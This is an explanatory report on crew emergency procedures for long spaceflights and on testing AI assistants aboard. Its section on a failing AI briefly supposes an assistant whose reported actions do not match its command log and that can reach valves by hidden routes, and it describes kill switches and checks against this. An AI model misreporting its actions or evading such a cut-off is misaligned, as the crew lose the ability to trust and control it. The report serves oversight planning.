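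Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed 123 people and received 25 replies, mostly from people who had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions. None of the 25 favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an assistant under human supervision, considered a permanent override essential and wanted near-perfect reliability in the most severe situations. All wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use.

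The 98 people who didn't reply may think differently, and preferences don't show how well a system works, since people can dislike one that would save their lives or like one that misleads them. The survey is more useful as a warning that a crew may refuse to use an assistant they can't override or had no part in shaping.

### A test plan

In every test, the crew should have the best non-AI aids, including any emergency chart. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the assistant is better than a bad manual. Planners should also set the pass marks before they see any results. Two reasonable pass marks are that the crew resolve clearly more faults with the assistant than without it, and that they do almost as well when its advice is wrong as they would alone.

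1. **Compare the crew with and without the assistant.** Prepare two equally hard sets of faults. Half the crews use the assistant for the first set and half for the second, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.
2. **Insert faults it has not seen.** People outside the development team should write these and keep them secret. Some should combine two failures, or have a cause missing from the assistant's list. In the ammonia scenario by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, for example, the software ranks three possible causes, so a tester could choose a fourth.
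3. **Make it wrong without warning.** The crew should agree beforehand that some advice will be wrong, but not know when. The first mistake should follow a long run of correct answers, because steady reliability makes people check less. Mistakes that the assistant really made in earlier tests, with its own explanations, are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.
4. **Remove it midway.** Switch the assistant off in the middle of a fault and record whether the crew know what it has already done and how long they take to carry on. A crew who do well with the assistant but badly after losing it need more practice without it.
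5. **Repeat the tests late in the mission.** By then the crew may be tired, out of practice and used to agreeing with the assistant. In flight, they should use a simulator that can't send commands to the ship, and abandon the drill if a real alarm sounds.

Telling the crew to expect mistakes will make them more alert than usual, so the third test will probably make them look better at catching mistakes than they are. Hiding the possibility might give a more realistic result, but a crew who later found out could stop trusting the assistant or the people who run their training.

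### How many rehearsals are enough

Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight experts. One engineer told them that things in space operations have to work "ten times out of ten". Ten successes in ten tries are weaker evidence than they sound. If the true failure rate is p and the rehearsals are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n rehearsals is:

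(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 rehearsals without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 such rehearsals.

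| Rehearsals, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few rehearsals. With a single failure, planners would need about 470 rehearsals, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. The rule also applies to Anderson's survey, where about 11% of the whole group could favour fully autonomous decisions even if the 25 people who replied were a random sample.

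A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. If alarms requiring immediate action were as frequent as on the space station, a Mars crew would have nearly 90 of them in three years. With a 1% chance of mishandling each one, the crew and their assistant would have about a 60% chance of at least one failure. Most of these failures would probably do little harm, but planners can't assume that all of them would. Anderson's respondents would accept more risk in scientific experiments than in life support, so 30 rehearsals might be enough for an assistant that helps only with experiments.

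Crews can't easily do hundreds of rehearsals. On the first HERA mission, the four crew members did 15 exercises with Daphne-AT, 12 alone and three as a group. At that pace, 300 exercises would take 20 missions. Repeated exercises by the same four people are also not independent, so using the formula overstates the evidence they provide.

Planners can save time by testing the assistant and the crew's response to its mistakes separately. Suppose engineers run the assistant on 3,000 simulated faults without a crew, and it gets 30 of them wrong, or 1%. They then replay those 30 mistakes to crews, who catch every one. By the rule of three, crews might still miss up to about 10% of such mistakes, so they would miss bad advice on at most roughly one fault in a thousand. Testing the assistant and crew together would take about 3,000 rehearsals to show the same thing.

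That estimate holds only if the simulated faults resemble the real ones, and engineers can simulate only the faults they have thought of. It also applies only to the version of the assistant that they tested. A newer language model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be different ones that the crew have never practised catching. If an update arrives halfway to Mars, the crew should keep using the old version until they have rehearsed with the new one.

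## Responding to an emergency before help can answer

Some emergencies will begin when the AI assistant, the computers or the link to Earth isn't working, however many faults the crew have rehearsed with the assistant. The space station's crews prepare for this with a three-step drill for leaks, fires and toxic air: warn, gather, work. Tobias and McMillan explain that without a clear structure, the station's many modules could overwhelm a crew in an emergency.

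Whoever notices the danger first sounds the alarm, unless the sensors already have. The alarm also starts the automatic safing. People in a few parts of the station may not hear it, so the rest of the crew keeps track of who is working there and goes to warn them. Everyone then meets at an agreed point, and the crew starts dealing with the emergency only once everyone is accounted for. The count takes time, but if the crew closed hatches first, they could seal someone in with the leak.

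### A leak

In a rapid leak, the software closes every valve that leads overboard and stops the fans and gas supplies. It also switches off equipment that low pressure would damage. Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, give it 30 seconds to close the valves. With the fans off, the crew may be able to hear the leak. They then work through these steps:

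1. They collect the printed procedures and a hand-held pressure gauge. One person notes the pressure and the time, and keeps track of reserve time from then on.
2. They silence the alarm, close any gas valves that somebody had opened by hand, and call mission control.
3. They check that the spacecraft that will take them home isn't leaking. They usually test it together with the module next to it, which has more room and better radios.
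4. They close off large sections of the station and then smaller ones, using the gauge to tell which side is losing air.
5. They stop searching when reserve time falls to ten minutes, when the pressure reaches 491 mmHg or when anyone shows signs of oxygen shortage. They retreat to a section they know is sound, which may be the return vehicle, and close the hatch.

The ten minutes are for the retreat. Anyone short of oxygen puts on a mask with about seven minutes' supply, so even someone wearing one can't stay to finish the search.

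Throughout the search, nobody closes a hatch between themselves and their return vehicle. The hatch mechanism could jam, or the air pressure could hold the hatch shut. The force on a closed hatch is:

force = pressure difference × area of the hatch

During a leak search, station procedures limit the force needed to reopen a hatch to 50 pounds, or about 220 newtons. On a round hatch 80 centimetres across, with an area of about 0.5 square metres, a pressure difference of 3.3 mmHg produces that force. If the pressure on one side is falling by 10 mmHg a minute, reopening the hatch will exceed the limit 20 seconds after the crew close it. Hatches have small valves for equalising the pressure, but a large leak can lower the pressure on one side faster than the valves can equalise it.

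Crews can now test a hatchway more safely by holding a light, flexible panel over the opening. The air pushes the panel towards the side with the leak, and the panel folds if someone needs to get through. Since 2020 the station has usually had return vehicles at opposite ends, so two groups can work outwards from the middle, each towards its own vehicle. If the leak forces one group to retreat, the other can finish the job.

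### A fire

Without gravity, hot air doesn't rise and draw in fresh air, so most flames are weaker than on Earth and may go out once the air stops moving. This is why a fire alarm automatically stops the fans and the oxygen supply. A lithium-ion battery can keep burning in still air because it releases its own oxygen.

The crew gather away from the fire and keep testing the air where they are. A fire in the open cabin is easy to find, but most of the equipment is behind panels. To search behind the panels, the crew put on masks and push a gas meter's probe through small holes made for the purpose. They cut the power to the burning equipment first and use an extinguisher if that fails. If the fire still burns, they shut down part of the module's power, then all of it, and leave.

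Tobias and McMillan add that the crew may close off the module and stop whenever they don't feel comfortable going on. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning the whole station. One is a fire that the crew can't put out or isolate without cutting off the way to their return vehicles. The other is air so contaminated that the masks and filters would run out before the station could clean it.

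Even choosing a mask takes practice. Oxygen masks are best for escaping, but they release oxygen, which is dangerous near a flame. Crews change to filter masks for the search. The filters don't remove carbon dioxide, so a crew member has to change back to an oxygen mask before using a carbon dioxide extinguisher.

The station has never had a fire, so nobody has had to use the full fire drill in a real one. Chen and colleagues count at least 20 automatic fire responses in six years, all of them false alarms. The worst smoke event produced 30 parts per million of carbon monoxide in one spot, and crews need masks at 200. The Russian station Mir had a serious fire in February 1997, with six people on the station, when an oxygen-generating canister burned and blocked the way to one of two docked capsules. That fire supports the rule about keeping a clear path, though the rest of the drill is based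 mainly on training.

### Working without computers or mission control

The leak drill needs only a gauge, a watch and printed charts that show the reserve time. Crews memorise the first steps wherever a delay would greatly increase the danger. For an ammonia leak, they know by heart to put on masks, leave the American segment and close the hatches, because they might breathe ammonia while looking up the steps.

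The fire drill depends more on computers. A failed device can point to several possible fire locations, based on how the station powers that device. Crews once had to work these out from many pages of tables, but an app now does it much faster. A crew can still fall back on the tables, but only if somebody updates them whenever the equipment changes and everyone has practised with them recently.

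NASA's descriptions also differ on who leads the response. Tobias and McMillan say the crew must not depend on any help from mission control, while Chen and colleagues say that after raising a fire alarm the crew report to mission control and follow its instructions. The two accounts are compatible on the station, where controllers normally answer in seconds. Procedures should require a more distant crew to report and carry on, because waiting for orders could delay them by 44 minutes.

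### When the AI is failing

Everything that keeps a crew alive should also keep working if they lose their AI during an emergency or take away its authority. The station's problems with ordinary sensors and software suggest how to prepare for this.

An AI that is wrong can be harder to notice than one that has crashed, because it may sound as fluent as ever. The crew should become suspicious if its account disagrees with a hand-held instrument, if it changes its diagnosis without new evidence, or if the command log doesn't match the actions it reported. If only its advice is bad, they can ignore it. They should inhibit it if it can change something and nobody can explain what it is doing.

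Blocking an AI's commands may be harder than pressing a switch. Chen and colleagues describe a cargo ship that kept setting off false fire alarms on the station. Teams blocked what they thought was the signal's main route, but the alarms continued because the same data reached the command computer by a second route. An AI could also have several routes to a valve: a direct command, a command it scheduled earlier, or a request that another program carries out automatically. One switch should cut all of them. The crew can test the switch by having the AI try to turn on a spare light.

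The switch must leave the sensors and the conventional safing running. The station's software originally responded to a leak by turning off the units that control cabin pressure, in case they were venting air. This also turned off the station's most accurate pressure sensors, just when the crew needed them. NASA changed the software to restart the units instead.

Once the AI can no longer act, every fan and valve stays at its last setting, which may be the wrong one. The crew therefore need a printed card that lists, for each function the AI controls, a safe manual setting and how long the function can go without attention. Suppose the AI was running the carbon dioxide scrubber and the scrubber has stopped. Four people breathe out about 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. In a ship with 200 cubic metres of air at room temperature, this raises the carbon dioxide pressure by about 0.35 mmHg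 an hour, so a rise of 3 mmHg takes more than eight hours. That gives the crew time to deal with an open overboard valve first. But they must keep the fans running, because without moving air the gas can collect around a sleeping person's face much sooner.

The last step is to confirm the true state of the ship with instruments that don't share the AI's data. Biased sensors and faults in data routing have set off the station's ammonia response several times, so a second screen showing the same data would not confirm an alarm. A crew member can look at the valve itself or take a reading with a hand-held meter. To monitor a sealed module, one station crew left a gauge inside where they could read it through the hatch window. If the AI later seems to work again, the crew should first give it read-only access to data, then restore its other powers one at a time after its readings have matched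 their own.

### Nowhere to retreat to

The slowest leak classed as rapid on the station, 0.87 mmHg a minute, gives the crew nearly six and a half hours of reserve time. Tobias and McMillan say a loss of air that takes 6.5 hours on the station would take less than ten minutes in Orion's small single cabin.

If Orion's cabin springs a leak, the crew start putting on their spacesuits at once instead of looking for it. Meanwhile, the spacecraft closes its overboard valves and adds oxygen so that the crew can think clearly. When the pressure has fallen to a little over half of normal, the spacecraft replaces the escaping gas to hold the pressure there for up to an hour. After the crew have sealed and connected their suits, it lets the remaining air escape. The suits can support them for up to six days, long enough to return from the Moon.

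A fire in Orion is worse in one respect because the crew have to stay in the smoke. They can't use bottled-oxygen masks because the added gas would soon raise the cabin pressure too far. Instead, they wear filter masks, put out the fire with water and fit a smoke filter to the cabin fan. After the worst fire it was designed for, the filter can take up to four hours to make the air safe to breathe for one hour. The crew use that hour to put on their suits. They can then return to Earth in the suits or, preferably, vent the cabin air into space and replace it with clean air.

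None of this would be enough near Mars. Six days in a suit would give a crew time to repair the ship, but not to get home. Their ship needs at least two compartments, each with air, controls and a radio, and able to support everyone for a long time. The hatch rule would then be never to close a hatch between yourself and a compartment that can keep you alive. Unlike a station crew, a Mars crew who retreat could not go home right away, so they would eventually have to repair the compartment they left or live without it for months. They should therefore divide the food, medicines and spare parts between the compartments before anything goes wrong.

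### Medical emergencies

On 7 January 2026, astronaut Mike Fincke was eating dinner on the station when he suddenly couldn't speak. Dunn (2026) reports in *He suddenly couldn't speak in space* that all six crewmates reached him within seconds and called flight surgeons on the ground. The crew also used the station's ultrasound machine. The episode lasted about 20 minutes, and Fincke felt fine afterwards.

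NASA decided the next day to bring all four members of Fincke's crew, Crew-11, home more than a month early, in the station's first medical evacuation. In Scientific American's *Astronauts Return to Earth in First ISS Medical Evacuation*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says the agency can return astronauts "in hours, not days". But Fincke was stable, so NASA followed its normal procedures to avoid adding risk, and the crew landed on 15 January. Their departure left three people on the station and postponed two spacewalks.

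If the crew had been near Mars at its furthest from Earth, the episode would have ended before their first message reached a doctor. By late March, after the crew had returned to Earth, doctors had ruled out a heart attack but still didn't know the cause. A Mars crew with a medical assistant aboard may likewise have to treat the symptoms they can see and watch the patient for weeks without a diagnosis.

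Nobody knows how often a crew will have a medical emergency serious enough to call for evacuation. The Space Review's *Prescriptions for space medicine* quotes NASA's chief medical officer, J.D. Polk, as saying that models had predicted an evacuation about every three years. At that rate, the chance of none in the station's first 25 years would have been about 1 in 4,000, so the models probably overestimated the rate, or crews treated some of the predicted cases aboard. On a three-year mission, the models' rate gives a 63% chance of at least one such case, while a rate of one case in 25 years gives 11%. The second figure is based on a single event, and neither accounts for a Mars crew's smaller size or greater exposure to radiation.

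Evacuations on Earth show how much the waiting time can vary:

| Place | Time until help or evacuation |
|---|---|
| Barents Sea, by helicopter | half within 2 h 33 min of the alarm; longest about 22 h |
| McMurdo station, Antarctica, July 2026 | about three days from request to aircraft |
| South Pole station, June 2016 | nine days for the whole operation |
| Space station, January 2026 | about a week; hours if necessary |
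| Artemis II, after leaving Earth orbit | more than a week |
| Mars | potentially years |

The first row comes from *Medical evacuations by search and rescue helicopters in the Barents Sea*, which covers 2000 to 2022. In Antarctica, weather delayed rescue more than distance did. Mendoza's *US citizen flown out of Antarctica in daring mid-winter rescue mission* reports that the flight to McMurdo took just over five hours, but severe weather had stopped an attempt two days earlier. The plane landed in darkness at −43°C. For the South Pole, the United States Antarctic Program's *South Pole Medical Evacuation Flight* (2016) describes two small aircraft that waited for good weather in Chile and again on the Antarctic coast. One then flew to the Pole while the other stayed behind in case the first needed rescuing.

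Evacuation takes too long to help in the first few minutes of an emergency. The Defense Health Agency's *Against all odds Wyoming guard airmen make history with Antarctic cardiac evacuation* (2025) describes a contractor at McMurdo whose heart stopped after he collapsed in the dining area. People at the station gave him chest compressions and several defibrillator shocks on the way to the clinic. McMurdo has firefighters and medical staff, but a crew of four might have only one medical officer, who could be the patient. Everyone in the crew should know how to use the defibrillator, and some drills should treat the medical officer as unconscious from the start.

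### Practising against delay

*No “Golden Hour” in Alaska*, a study of 1,579 medical flights from remote villages, separates the time people took to decide from the time they waited for an aircraft and the time in the air. A crew can time their drills in the same way, from alarm to gathering, from gathering to the first protective step, and from there to a safe state. Four common causes of delay need different drills:

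| Cause of delay | Real example | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | At least 20 false fire responses in six years | Sound the alarm at a time the crew don't expect, and time how long they take to gather |
| Search for confirmation | In 2015, the crew took off their masks before anyone had tested the suspect air | Give conflicting readings; the crew pass only if they take shelter first and investigate from there |
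| Waiting for permission | On Deepwater Horizon, the master asked the manager before trying to disconnect | Have the commander play unconscious as reserve time reaches ten minutes |
| Lost communication | Confusion over shelter on the station in June 2026 | Cut the link as the alarm sounds, with one person working out of earshot |

In the last example, NASA ordered astronauts to shelter from a Russian repair that didn't go ahead. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks* (Billings, 2026) suggests that the two control centres may have misunderstood each other. Taking shelter was harmless, but a misunderstanding that let a repair start before anyone had taken shelter could have been dangerous.

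Surprise drills have a drawback, because each one is another alarm without real danger. A planner can limit this by holding only a few and telling the crew the week of each drill but not the hour. A drill should never disable real protection, and everyone needs to agree beforehand on a phrase that ends the exercise if a real alarm sounds.

### Care and inquiry afterwards

When the danger is over, the crew are tired and less ready for another emergency. They may have used up masks, filters, extinguishers and stored gas. The commander should have somebody count what is left and move it to where the crew would need it next. Anyone who breathed smoke or thin air needs a medical check, and the people who did the hardest work should sleep first, even if that delays repairs.

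People can also feel guilty about things they couldn't help. Fincke kept apologising for the cancelled spacewalk and his crewmates' early return until Isaacman ordered him to stop. His colleagues told him, "This was space, right?" A crew on a long mission must keep living with whoever made a mistake, so the commander should say something similar early and in front of everyone. Each person should also have a private way to write or talk to a doctor or psychologist on Earth, but using it should be optional, because trials have found that a single compulsory session going over a traumatic event doesn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder.

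The first inquiry has to start before the crew get home, because the same fault may soon happen again. Before anyone resets the equipment, somebody should photograph it and save the logs and the AI's messages. Each person should write down what they saw before the crew discuss it, because discussion soon makes people's memories start to match. Investigators on Earth can then ask what each person knew at the time, what the screens showed and which step of the drill was too slow. They should send the crew their findings before publishing them.

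A no-blame inquiry can still find that someone was reckless, like the safety driver who had a television programme playing. But it shouldn't punish an honest mistake or a false alarm raised in good faith, or the next person to smell smoke may wait until they are sure before reporting it. Privacy matters for the same reason. NASA didn't name Fincke as the patient, and he identified himself only in late February, to end public speculation. He has given few medical details because NASA wants other astronauts to be able to report problems without fearing publicity. The agency is searching other astronauts' medical records for similar episodes.
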